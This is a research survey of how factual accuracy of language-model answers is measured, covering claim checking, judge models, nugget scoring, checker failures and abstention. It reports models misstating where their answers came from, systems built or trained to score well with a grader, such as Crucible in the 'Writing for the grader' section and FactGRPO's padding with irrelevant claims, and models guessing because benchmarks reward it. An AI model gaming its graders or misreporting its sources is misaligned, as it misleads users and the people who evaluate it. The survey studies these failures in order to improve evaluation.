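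Another approach is to ask the model where it got the answer. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Context or Knowledge* on four open models with 7 to 32 billion weights. A model that read "The capital of France is Tokyo" and answered "Tokyo" would report that the answer came from the document. The report never changed when the researchers deleted or replaced the document after the model answered but before they asked about the source.

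A model stores numbers for each token it processes and can use them later. The researchers took the numbers for the question and answer from a run with a supporting document and copied them into a run with an irrelevant document, where the model had given the same answer. The model's report of its source switched from "knowledge" to "context" every time. The models were therefore drawing on a trace of how they had processed the question, instead of checking the document again. Such a trace could help to answer the causal question. But the researchers kept only runs in which the model had originally reported the expected source, so their results do not show how often a model's account of its sources is accurate.

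### What the audit of Google's AI Overviews found

The largest logical test so far examined Google's AI Overviews, which Google says reach over two billion people. Between 13 March and 21 April 2026, Xu and colleagues sent Google 55,393 trending searches. Google returned an AI Overview for 7,583 of them (13.7%), and for 64.7% of those phrased as questions. The language model Grok 4.1 Fast extracted atomic claims from the overviews and gave 98,020 of them one of five labels.

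| Label | Example of a claim | What the cited pages contained | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* | the same statement | 84.6% |
| Vague | The 2026 Oscars would end at about 10:30 p.m. | that time for the 2025 ceremony, and the usual length | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | *Good Grief* is a 2024 film | 2023 on one page, 2024 on another | 1.4% |
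| Incorrect | Artemis II orbits the Moon | a flight around the Moon without entering orbit | 2.7% |
| Omitted | AXS sells tickets for the Coachella festival | other ticket sellers, but not AXS | 7.0% |

The last three labels cover the 11.0% of claims that were unsupported, and most of these claims did not appear in the pages. The unsupported claims were spread across many overviews, so only 41.9% of the overviews had support for every claim.

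Two people checked 100 of Grok's verdicts and agreed with 98. Grok did less well at splitting the overviews into claims. It missed about a sixth of the facts in a sample of 100 overviews, so the audit never tested them.

An unsupported claim can still be true. Weather searches are the clearest example. Only 48% of claims in the climate category had support, the lowest share of any subject. Google takes temperatures and forecasts from a live feed, while the cited pages change continuously. If an overview gives a temperature of 18 degrees and the cited page gives 15 when the researchers save it a few hours later, the claim fails the check even though it was right when Google displayed it.

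The missing evidence may also be on a page that the researchers did not read. They left out social media and video sites such as Reddit and YouTube, which supplied 14% of the citations. More than half of the unsupported claims were in overviews that cited at least one such page. If those pages supported all of these claims, the unsupported rate would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%. Some of the remaining claims could still be true. AXS may well sell Coachella tickets even if no cited page says so. A claim that contradicts its source is more worrying, because either the overview or the page must be wrong.

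Other audits found much less support. Oumi found support for 67% of claims, but checked them only against the page extracts that Google had highlighted. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) collected overviews for 3,611 health questions in September 2026. They estimate that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the statements they could check, plus or minus about 12 points. One overview included advice to keep a child awake after a bump to the head, but none of the cited pages did.

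Xu and colleagues had found support for 94.8% of health claims. Agnoli and colleagues used a stricter judge model, which explains part of the difference, though their estimate already tries to correct for it. But when people checked 100 of the health statements, they found support for only 67%. Harder questions probably explain some of the difference too. Xu and colleagues used short trending searches, only 74 of which produced a health overview, while Agnoli and colleagues used long descriptions of medical problems.

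Agnoli and colleagues also graded the health overviews against criteria written by physicians and found no relationship between an overview's accuracy and how well its sources supported its claims (a correlation of 0.01). Overviews without citations scored about as well as those with them. Gemini may have written many of the answers from memory and added citations later, but the audit cannot show this without a version of Gemini that has no search. The grading may also hide a relationship, because omissions accounted for 89% of the accuracy points the overviews lost, and comparing claims with sources cannot reveal omissions.

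Walters and colleagues found a much closer relationship on questions about a single changed fact. When a model gave an outdated answer, the page it cited contradicted that answer in 27 of 33 cases, compared with only 6 of 694 when the answer was current. The search results in that test always included an up-to-date page, so a reader who followed the citation would usually have found the mistake.

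## Telling correct answers from plausible ones

Comparing an answer with its cited pages can't settle whether the answer is true or whether it addresses the question. The wording rarely helps either, because a language model produces wrong answers in the same way as right ones. Suppose a model has written "Jonathan Swift, who came from" and gives "Dublin" a probability of 0.8 and "Nottinghamshire" 0.1. If it picks words at these rates, one answer in ten will name Nottinghamshire, in a sentence that otherwise matches the correct one. Later training does not necessarily fix this. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that tuning models to give answers people prefer can make them less factual.

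Asking the model again reveals some guesses, because a guess may change between attempts, but many errors stay the same. Julka (2026), in *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path*, asked a system five times which pharaoh the temple in front of the Osireion, an ancient Egyptian monument, honours. It answered "Ramesses II" every time instead of Seti I, because its retriever kept selecting the pharaoh of a neighbouring temple. Across six sets of questions, 59% of the wrong answers from a system with dense retrieval were the same in all five attempts, as were 42% of those from a system that searched a graph of linked facts.

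A grader therefore has to compare the answer with something outside the model. Grading methods differ in what they compare and which mistakes they miss. These three answers to "Who wrote Gulliver's Travels, and where was he from?" show the differences.

| | Answer | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | "Jonathan Swift, who came from Dublin." | correct |
| Embellished | "Jonathan Swift, the satirist from Nottinghamshire, wrote Gulliver's Travels, which Benjamin Motte published on 28 October 1726." | fluent, with one false detail that spoils half the answer |
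| Off-topic | "Benjamin Motte published Gulliver's Travels on 28 October 1726. Its hero, Lemuel Gulliver, came from Nottinghamshire." | true, but answers neither half |

### Matching words against a reference

Researchers have long graded short answers by *exact match*. A program converts the answer to lower case, removes punctuation and articles, and accepts it only if it is then identical to one of the reference answers. If the only reference is "Jonathan Swift, Dublin", all three answers fail, including the plain one.

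Many papers also report a word-overlap score that gives partial credit. If $P$ is the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference, and $R$ is the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer, then

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The plain answer has six words, three of which are in the reference, so $P$ is 0.5, $R$ is 1 and $F_1$ is 0.67. The embellished answer gets 0.21 and the off-topic one gets zero. The order is right, but the embellished answer loses most of its points for being long. The short wrong answer "Jonathan Swift, Nottinghamshire" gets 0.67, the same as the plain one.

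Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, measured how often exact match rejects correct answers. They took 301 questions from Natural Questions, collected 1,490 distinct answers from 12 systems, and judged each by hand, using a search engine.

| System | Correct by exact match | Correct by human judgement |
|---|---|---|
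| InstructGPT, given only the question | 12.6% | 71.4% |
| InstructGPT, also given 64 sample questions and answers | 33.9% | 75.8% |
| Fusion-in-Decoder | 47.8% | 64.8% |
| EMDR², a jointly trained retriever and generator | 53.2% | 73.1% |

InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, tended to reply in full sentences. When it was given the sample answers to imitate, its exact-match score almost tripled, while its accuracy as judged by humans rose by about four points. A developer can therefore raise exact-match scores by teaching a system to give shorter answers, without adding to its knowledge. Exact match ranked InstructGPT with the sample answers 11th of the 12 systems, while the human graders ranked it first.

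More than half of the wrongly rejected answers had the same meaning as a reference answer but were written differently, such as "B. R. Ambedkar" and "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar", or "s-block" and "s block". Others were correct but missing from the reference answers. For example, when asked for an earlier name of Beijing, one system answered "Jicheng", but the reference was "Peking".

### Judge models with a reference answer

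A judge model can recognise that two names refer to the same person. Kamalloo and colleagues gave InstructGPT the question, the reference and a system's answer, and asked whether the answer was correct. They compared the resulting ranking of 12 systems with the human ranking using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of systems in the same order and −1 if they put every pair in opposite orders. The judge reached 0.75 and exact match 0.23. If there are no ties, the judge ordered about 88% of pairs as the humans did, and exact match about 62%.

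A good judge would accept the plain answer to the Swift question and reject the other two. The judges of 2023 were less reliable when a wrong answer was detailed. For example, InstructGPT answered a question about the best-actor Oscar of 1975 with an elaborate account of Jack Nicholson, who won it in 1976. The researchers found 47 wrong answers from InstructGPT with content they could not trace to any source. As judges, InstructGPT accepted 30 of these and GPT-4 accepted 9. InstructGPT was grading its own answers, so the same false information that led it to write them may have led it to accept them.

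Automatic judges also reject correct answers. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) compared five systems on Natural Questions. A GPT-3.5 judge marked 54.1% of the answers from Microsoft's Bing Chat correct, the lowest share of the five, but human graders marked 78.2% correct, the second highest.

Current judges are better but still grade some answers differently. Amatya and colleagues graded answers to TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, first with GPT-4o and then with gpt-oss-120b. Switching judges changed up to a third of the grades. The two largest drops in accuracy in the study appeared with both judges, so a large difference between systems may still appear under a different judge when a small one would not.

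Even a perfect comparison checks only the facts in the reference. Suppose the embellished answer said "Dublin" but dated the book to 1728. The answer would contain both facts in the reference, which gives no date, so the judge would probably accept it. The judge could use its own knowledge to reject the date, but then the grade would depend on what that knowledge included. This matters little for a six-word answer, but a page-long answer can make dozens of claims that no reference mentions.

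### Checking every claim

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, proposed splitting a long text into atomic claims and checking each against a chosen source, such as Wikipedia. The score is the share of claims that the source supports:

$$P=\frac{S}{T}$$

where $T$ is the number of claims and $S$ the number supported. They split below the level of the sentence because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information.

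Researchers had three systems from early 2023 write biographies of 183 people, and freelancers checked the claims at a cost of about $4 per text. ChatGPT, without search, scored 58%, and Perplexity, which searches the web, scored 71%. To avoid the cost, the researchers also built an automatic version. One model splits the text into claims, and another checks each claim against retrieved passages. The best version for each system came within two points of the human score, partly because wrong verdicts in opposite directions cancelled out. ChatGPT was the better checker of individual claims, but its errors were mostly accepting unsupported ones. So for two of the three systems, a weaker checker that erred in both directions gave a more accurate overall score.

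The plain answer about Swift makes two claims, both true, and scores 100%. The embellished answer makes five: Swift was a satirist, he came from Nottinghamshire, he wrote the book, Motte published it, and it appeared on 28 October 1726. Four are true, so it scores 80% even though it gets half the question wrong. The off-topic answer makes four true claims and scores 100%. Human graders in the original study could label a claim irrelevant, which lowered the score, but the automatic version has no such label.

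The score also depends on how a program splits the text into claims. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) applied several splitting methods to the same biographies and got different scores. If a program divides the publication date into a day, a month and a year, the embellished answer contains seven claims, six of them true, and its score rises to 86%.

A system can also raise its score by choosing its claims carefully. *Core* (2024) points out that a biography of Joe Biden that repeats "Biden is a human" ten times would be 100% accurate, and proposes counting only distinct, informative claims. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) describes a harder case, a paragraph that combines the lives of two men called Dick Hanley, one an American football figure and the other a swimmer. Each claim is true of one of them, so the paragraph scores 100% even though no such person existed.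 A checker has to decide which Dick Hanley the text is about and then check every claim against that man's biography.

A system that writes only one safe sentence also gets full marks, so Min and colleagues recommended reporting how many claims a system makes and how often it declines to answer. Later measures include the amount of information in the score.

### Rewarding detail

SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (2024), checks claims with Google Search instead of a fixed collection. It first rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone, for instance by replacing "he" with "Jonathan Swift", and discards claims that are irrelevant to the question. Nobody can list every true fact that a long answer might include, so recall is measured against a target number of supported claims, $K$:

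$$R_K=\min\left(1,\frac{S}{K}\right),\qquad F_1@K=\frac{2PR_K}{P+R_K}$$

Suppose an answer makes 10 claims, 8 of them supported, and $K$ is 16. Precision is 0.8, recall is 0.5, and $F_1@16$ is about 0.62. If the answer instead makes 20 claims, 16 of them supported, precision stays at 0.8, recall reaches 1, and the score rises to about 0.89. Supported claims beyond the 16th don't increase recall.

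The choice of $K$ can matter as much as the quality of the answer. *HalluLens* (2025) repeats some early SAFE results, in which GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 with $K$ set to 64 but 66.4 with $K$ set to 178. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision, 92.8%, but scored only 73.5 with $K$ set to 64 because it wrote less. The test prompts also encouraged long answers. *FactAlign* (2024), which follows the same procedure, adds a request for as many details and examples as possible.

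Researchers often set $K$ to the median number of claims in a group of answers. The three answers about Swift make two, five and four claims, so $K$ would be 4. Without a relevance check, the plain answer gets 0.67, the embellished one 0.89 and the off-topic one 1.00, the reverse of the right order. A perfect relevance check would keep only the claims about who wrote the book and where he came from. The scores would then be 0.67, 0.33 and 0, which is the right order, but the complete and correct answer would still lose a third of the marks because it is short.

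Real relevance checks are imperfect. VeriScore, a later version of this method, omits the check because its developers argued that SAFE's also removed many claims worth verifying. Amatya and colleagues restored a relevance check in an October 2026 study of five training methods meant to make models more factual. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, with each method, had it write about 490 biographies from memory, and checked the claims against web search results. The table shows results for three of the methods and counts only relevant claims as supported.

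| Training | Supported claims per biography | Precision | $F_1@20$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6 | 28% | 0.33 |
| FactGRPO | 9.0 | 30% | 0.34 |
| KnowRL | 10.0 | 24% | 0.29 |
| FAITH | 0.4 | 37% | 0.04 |

FAITH has the highest precision, but it trained the model to answer in a few words. FactGRPO's gain in $F_1$ is small but statistically significant, and far below what its developers reported. These low figures come from a small model without search, so they are weak evidence of how accurate current frontier models are.

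FactGRPO's reward increases with the number of supported claims, even when they are irrelevant to the request. About two fifths of the long answers contained such irrelevant claims, whichever method was used to train the model. Filtering them out lowered precision by 4 to 7 points for biographies and by 11 to 15 points for more general questions. Two people who checked claims the filter had removed found that only 55% were irrelevant, so these drops are an upper limit.

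Details of the scoring affected the results more than the training did. When the researchers calculated $K$ from a different group of models, $F_1$ for identical answers moved by more than 0.1. When they checked each biography against its subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search, precision fell by about 20 points for the methods that wrote at length. The program labels a true claim it finds no evidence for the same way as a false one, and a single article contains less evidence than the web. $F_1@K$ scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless the papers used the same $K$, evidence and judge.

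More searching does not always produce a better verdict. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) gives an example in which SAFE ran five searches on a single claim, and repetitive excerpts led it to the wrong conclusion that the film *City of God* had 50 Academy Award nominations. A program that ran one search and read the top five results more carefully judged the claim correctly.

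### Starting from the question

The *nugget* method starts from what a good answer should say, whereas the claim-based measures all start from what the answer does say. A nugget is a short fact. A good answer must include every *vital* nugget, while *okay* nuggets are useful but optional. The method dates from the 2003 question-answering contest at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly event run by the US standards agency NIST. Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Nugget Recall*, revived it for TREC's 2024 contest on retrieval-augmented generation.

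In their automatic version, GPT-4o goes through the documents relevant to a question and builds up a list of at most 30 nuggets. It labels each as vital or okay, and the program keeps the 20 most important. GPT-4o then reads each system's answer and decides whether the answer supports each nugget fully, partly or not at all. The main score is

$$V=\frac{\text{vital nuggets fully supported}}{\text{all vital nuggets}}$$

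For the question "how did african rulers contribute to the triangle trade", one "vital" nugget was that African rulers captured people and sold them to Europeans as slaves. Another nugget, that the trade increased slavery within Africa, was rated only "okay".

The Swift question has two vital nuggets, that Swift wrote the book and that he came from Dublin. The plain answer contains both, the embellished answer contains one, and the off-topic answer contains neither. The table compares these results with the earlier scores.

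| Method | Plain | Embellished | Off-topic | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 0 | 0 | rejects correct answers in other words |
| Word overlap | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0 | gives "Jonathan Swift, Nottinghamshire" 0.67 too |
| Judge with a reference, working well | correct | wrong | wrong | can't check facts missing from the reference |
| FActScore, automatic | 100% | 80% | 100% | ignores relevance and omissions |
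| $F_1@4$, no relevance check | 0.67 | 0.89 | 1.00 | rewards length and filler |
| Vital nuggets | 100% | 50% | 0% | ignores false additions |

The nugget score gets all three right, but it has a blind spot of its own. Adding "He wrote it in prison" to the plain answer would leave its score at 100%, because the method looks only for facts that should be there. Pradeep and colleagues say plainly that they measure recall and nothing else. A nugget score and a claim-by-claim check fail in opposite ways, so a long answer needs both. (BLEU and ROUGE do neither job.)

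### Model graders and human graders at TREC

Writing nuggets by hand took NIST's assessors about two and a half hours per question, while editing a list drafted by GPT-4o took about one hour. Pradeep and colleagues tested how much of this work a model could replace by comparing rankings of 45 entries. The fully automatic ranking had a τ of 0.89 with the ranking by assessors who edited drafted lists, and 0.73 with the ranking by assessors who wrote their own. The lower figure may partly reflect the smaller number of questions in that comparison, 20 instead of 36. A model's draft may also influence what assessors consider important.

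On individual questions, the average τ was only 0.36 to 0.54. A τ of 0.36 means that the two methods ranked about 68% of pairs of answers in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. Averaging over many questions removes most of this noise, so an automatic score can help to choose between two systems, but it is weak evidence about which of two particular answers is better.

The 2025 contest used longer requests, each covering several aspects of a topic, and limited answers to 400 words. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best entry contained 39% of the vital nuggets for the 22 requests that the assessors graded. Some requests may have had more vital nuggets than 400 words could hold. *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (2026) describes an entry to the 2026 contest.

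In the 2025 contest, the best entry scored 39% when assessors graded its answers and 48% when GPT-4.1 graded the same answers against the same nuggets. All 20 entries that the assessors had graded in this way scored 3 to 16 points higher with the model. In 2024, GPT-4o was stricter than the assessors and often gave partial credit where they gave full credit. Both the model and the prompts changed between the two years, and the published results don't show which change reversed the bias. Because the bias differs from entry to entry as well as from year to year, subtracting a fixed number of points from every model-graded score would not correct for it.

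### Writing for the grader

Developers can also build the grading method into the system under test. Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Insider Knowledge*, did this deliberately with a system called Crucible, which drafts its own nuggets and then writes a report to cover them. They tested it on 19 report requests from TREC, with nuggets that people had written without help from a language model. When Crucible received these nuggets in advance and discarded every sentence that failed the judge's checks, it scored between 0.97 and 0.99 on all four measures. But when they compared one of the optimised reports with an ordinary one on the same subject, they disagreed about which contained more relevant facts.

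Even when nobody cheats, a system can get a milder version of the advantage that a leak gives. Many graders now use a language model to draft the nuggets, and a system that plans its answer with a similar model will predict some of them. In other contests in 2025, the researchers entered systems that filtered their citations with a judge model. Where a model did the grading, the filter raised the citation support score from 0.83 to 0.99, and all the filtered versions looked about equally good. Scores for different versions ranged from 0.59 to 0.80 where people did the grading.

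Writing for the grader may also improve the answer. Dietz and colleagues recommend that systems check whether a citation supports a sentence, which is useful. But once the same judge has both edited and graded the answer, the score no longer measures how much of the improvement is real. They recommend keeping the nuggets and prompts secret and running the evaluation on a platform where developers cannot see them. Using a different judge for grading would also help. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024) uses another control: it adds a sentence with no facts in it, such as "The summary entails information in the document", and checks whether the score changes.

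### When the checker can't find the error

Even a checker that nobody has tried to fool can miss most of the mistakes. Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?*, tested a checker on long answers to questions about mental health and prenatal care. Clinicians had marked the false statements, and five other clinicians reviewed some of these judgements. The checker split the answers into claims and retrieved ten passages for each from 30.3 million passages of medical literature. GPT-5.4 then labelled each claim as supported, refuted, lacking evidence or ambiguous.

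| Labels treated as a sign of error | Clinicians' errors found | Share of alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Refuted | 25.6% | 56.4% |
| Refuted or lacking evidence | 41.9% | 46.8% |
| Refuted, lacking evidence or ambiguous | 55.8% | 47.1% |

The checker misses about three in four errors if it flags only the claims it refutes. Flagging every doubtful claim catches more than half of the errors, but then most of the claims it flags are not errors. The same system refuted 81.4% of the false claims in SciFact, a set of scientific claims that experts wrote from research articles. A high score on such a test is therefore a poor guide to how well a checker will do on free-form medical advice.

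Several obvious changes did not help find more errors. The retriever was already the best of four, and replacing the medical collection with Google Search reduced the share of errors found from 25.6% to 17.4%. Giving GPT-5.4 more time to reason used eight times as many tokens but found no more errors.

Medical evidence often exists but does not match the claim closely enough. An answer might say that adults can take 400 mg of ibuprofen every six hours, while the retrieved passage gives a dose per kilogram of body weight. Or the claim might be about older patients, while the passage describes a trial of men under 65. Huang and colleagues graded 200 passages from each retriever on five qualities, including whether they concerned the right group of patients and whether they affirmed or contradicted the claim. Only 14.5% of the best retriever's passages met all five. The checker has to select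 evidence, just as the system that wrote the answer did, and can fail for the same reasons.

A second model, Claude Opus 4.7, examined the written reasoning behind each of GPT-5.4's verdicts and found all of it sound in 89% of cases. The most common fault was concluding more than the evidence allowed. Mistral Small 3, an older and smaller model, found more of the clinicians' errors (34.9%), but its reasoning was sound in only 64% of cases, so some of its successes were probably luck. GPT-5.4 missed three quarters of the errors even though its reasoning was usually sound, so the larger problem is probably the evidence.

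Checkers can be too strict as well as too lenient. In the study of biographies and general questions by Amatya and colleagues, two people labelled 300 claims. Where they agreed, the checker was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. It was too strict, probably because support for true claims about minor details is hard to find. The medical checker was too lenient. Anyone using a checker on a new subject needs an expert to check a sample of the claims it accepts and a sample of those it rejects, because an overall rate of agreement can hide either problem.

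### People as graders

Human judgement is the standard for all these tests, but people disagree too. In the study by Kamalloo and colleagues, two graders differed on 202 of the 1,490 short answers (13.6%), mostly because the question was ambiguous, asked for a list or had an answer that changes over time. The freelancers who checked biographies for Min and colleagues had an easier task because they used Wikipedia as a fixed standard, and they agreed on 88% to 96% of claims, depending on the system. The two people who labelled 300 claims for Amatya and colleagues agreed on 78%, and both thought that 24 of the 300 were not actually claims.

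Graders can spot fluent but wrong answers when they have the facts in front of them and are asked about correctness separately. In the FeTaQA study, for example, graders marked most of one system's fluent answers as wrong. Readers without such help do worse. The students who compared ELI5 answers showed little preference between those written from relevant passages and those written from random ones. Detailed answers also take longer to check, since a grader has to look up the details as well as the main point.

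A grader who checks the first few sentences of a long answer and trusts the rest will tend to overrate it. In 2023, Min and colleagues tested three systems, and all were less accurate towards the end of a biography. Their explanation is that the facts people usually mention first, such as nationality and profession, are also the most common in the training text, and that early mistakes lead to later ones.

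Citations can reassure readers even when they are no sign of accuracy. In the same study, Perplexity attached a citation to 36.0% of the sentences that Wikipedia supported and to 37.6% of those it did not, so the presence of a citation did not help distinguish supported sentences from unsupported ones. Yet one of the researchers who compared Crucible's reports for Dietz and colleagues felt less suspicious of the information in the report whose citations seemed more faithful. That is one person's impression, and those citations had passed a check, which a reader cannot tell from the links alone.

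Graders can reduce these effects by working blind and looking things up. Kamalloo and colleagues did not tell their graders which system had written an answer, or whether it was the official reference answer, and allowed them to search for evidence. NIST had the person who wrote or edited the nuggets for a question also grade the answers. This makes the grades more consistent, but they reflect one person's view of what a good answer needs.

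## Declining to answer

Most of the scores described so far give a system no credit for saying that it cannot answer, even when that is the best reply. *Abstention*, or declining to answer, hardly arises in data-to-text generation, because a system can always state the facts it is given, such as the seven triples about *Gulliver's Travels*. But if a user asks what Benjamin Motte paid Swift for the book, none of those triples contains the answer, and a question-answering system that names a sum is guessing.

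### Questions that should not get a direct answer

| Situation | Example | Best reply |
|---|---|---|
| The collection does not contain the answer | today's weather, when the system has only a 2018 copy of Wikipedia | decline, or look elsewhere |
| The retriever missed the answer | Swift's birthplace, when the search returned only facts about the publisher | search again |
| The question could mean several things | "What does PGGB stand for?" | ask for context |
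| The question rests on a false premise | "In which year did Benjamin Motte write Gulliver's Travels?" | say that Swift wrote it and Motte published it |

A generator receives only the passages that the retriever returned, so it can't determine whether a missing fact is absent from the collection or the search failed to find it. A single failed search is therefore weak evidence that no answer exists.

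A false premise is different because the evidence may be enough to correct it. "I don't know" would be a poor reply to the question about Motte, since two of the triples show why its premise is false. Tests that sort every reply into right, wrong or declined have no obvious category for such a correction unless the reference answer includes it.

### Why guessing pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. His birthday is in autumn. They explain such guesses with an argument in four steps:

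1. **Training leaves a model unsure of some facts.** Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but no pattern predicts a stranger's birthday. In a simplified setting, Kalai and colleagues prove that a model fresh from learning to predict text will be wrong at least about as often as facts appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, it should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The proof assumes that the model's probabilities are roughly *calibrated*, meaning that they match how often it is right.
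2. **Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for anything else.** Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that the researchers examined work this way. The tenth, WildBench, may rate "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains factual errors.
3. **Under that rule, a guess never scores worse than silence.** A guess with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average, and silence earns none. Since at least one possible answer is right, some guess always has a $p$ above zero.
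4. **Developers choose models and training methods by their scores.** Methods that make a model guess therefore look better than methods that make it admit uncertainty.

The claim about guesses can be checked with arithmetic and a benchmark's scoring rules, which anyone can look up. It is harder to establish how strongly those rules affect a finished model, and Kalai and colleagues do not measure this. Other parts of training may have a similar effect. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers, so a model trained on their preferences can learn to sound sure.

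*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the version that Kalai and colleagues published in *Nature*, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| Declined | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Correct when told that only correct answers earn credit | 21.8% | 20.2% |

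Ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini ahead of GPT-5-mini, although o4-mini gave almost four times as many wrong answers. GPT-5-mini scored lower because it declined to answer more often. When the prompt told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini almost stopped declining and scored slightly higher than o4-mini.

### Putting a price on wrong answers

The remedy is to deduct points for errors. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $L$ points. If the system's answer has probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is

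$$p-(1-p)L$$

This is positive only when $p>L/(1+L)$. To make a chosen threshold $t$ the break-even point, set $L/(1+L)=t$ and solve for $L$:

$$L=\frac{t}{1-t}$$

For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2, which is a slip. A penalty of 2 gives a threshold of two thirds.)

| Probability of being right | Expected score of answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
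| 90% | 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 | answer |
| 80% | 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 | answer |
| 75% | 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0 | either |
| 50% | 0.5 − 0.5 × 3 = −1 | decline |

The last row describes a system that has found one page giving Dublin as Swift's birthplace and another giving Leicester, with no reason to prefer either. Ordinary accuracy is the case where $L$ is 0, so the threshold is also 0 and guessing is always better than declining.

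India's JEE examination penalizes wrong answers, as the American SAT once did. Kalai and colleagues add that the prompt should state the penalty, an approach they call an *open rubric*. A model can then guess when guessing is harmless and decline to answer when it isn't, as a student who knows the marking scheme would.

In February 2026, they tested this with four models and a simple way of reducing errors. The model answers a question twice and declines if it judges that the two answers don't agree. The table shows average scores per question on SimpleQA.

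| Model | Accuracy, no rubric stated | The same, with the check | Score with a stated penalty of 1 | The same, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

A developer would adopt the check if errors lose points, but not if only accuracy counts. The check also helped when the researchers deducted a point for errors without telling the models, so most of its advantage comes from the penalty itself. Telling the models about the penalty raised their scores even without the check, by between 0.03 (Gemini) and 0.20 (Grok).

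The models were not cautious enough even when the penalty was stated. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by declining every question. The formula gives the right rule when a system estimates its $p$ accurately, but these models overestimated it.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely say how sure they want a system to be, so a test that states a confidence threshold is less like ordinary use than one that doesn't. The right threshold also depends on the question, since inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the load limit of a lift. A benchmark could assign each question its own hidden penalty for wrong answers, but people would disagree about the penalties. Testing a model at several stated thresholds avoids that dispute and shows whether the model can adjust to them, but not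 whether it would choose a sensible threshold unprompted.

Better search alone would not eliminate false answers, because, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out, some questions have no available answer. When a search fails, a test that does not penalize errors still rewards guessing. The same page says false answers are not inevitable, because a model can decline. Kalai and colleagues give the extreme case of a program with a fixed list of answers and a calculator, which says "I don't know" to everything else. It would never be wrong, but it would be of little use, so the practical problem is to decline at the right times.

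### Models with too little evidence

To study this under retrieval, Joren and colleagues needed to know which questions a model *could* answer from its passages. They labelled 115 examples by hand as sufficient or insufficient, deliberately including passages that named the right people but left out the needed fact. They then prompted Gemini 1.5 Pro to label the examples by listing what a reader would need to establish, including any assumptions in the question, working through the list and giving a verdict. Its verdicts matched the human labels 93% of the time, compared with 81% for checking whether the passages contained the reference answer.

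The following results use the human labels, which marked the evidence as sufficient for 63 questions and insufficient for 52.

| Model | Sufficient: correct | Declined | Wrong | Insufficient: correct | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84% | 2% | 14% | 10% | 50% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 83% | 5% | 13% | 23% | 62% | 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 11% | 3% | 10% | 54% | 37% |
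| Gemma 2 27B | 71% | 3% | 25% | 10% | 56% | 35% |

The models usually declined to answer when the evidence was insufficient, but three of the four still gave a wrong answer more than a third of the time. Gemini and Gemma also made many errors with sufficient evidence, so better retrieval alone would not have fixed those errors.

The models declined less often when they were given passages. In one comparison, Claude declined 84% of questions without passages and 52% with them, and Gemini went from 100% to 19%. Some of this drop is intended, since retrieval makes more questions answerable. But wrong answers can also increase. Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, report that Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no passages and 66.1% wrongly with insufficient ones. The second figure covers only questions whose passages were insufficient.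 Those questions may be harder, so the passages may not account for the whole increase.

These models are from 2024, and newer tests show that whether a model declines depends heavily on its instructions and the passages it is given. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) reports that a model told to use only its passages declined every time they were irrelevant. Irrelevant passages are easier to recognise as insufficient than a page about the right person that lacks one fact, and Joren and colleagues deliberately included many examples of the harder kind. They left out the false-premise questions in FreshQA, one of their datasets, so their results do not show whether models would correct a false premise.

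### Deciding which questions to answer

Declining whenever a checker classifies the evidence as insufficient discards many correct answers. On MuSiQue's multi-hop questions, GPT-4o answered correctly 61% of the time when Gemini had classified the evidence as insufficient. Some questions offer few choices, such as which of two bands has more members, so a guess can be right. In other cases, the passages supply one fact and the model supplies the other from memory.

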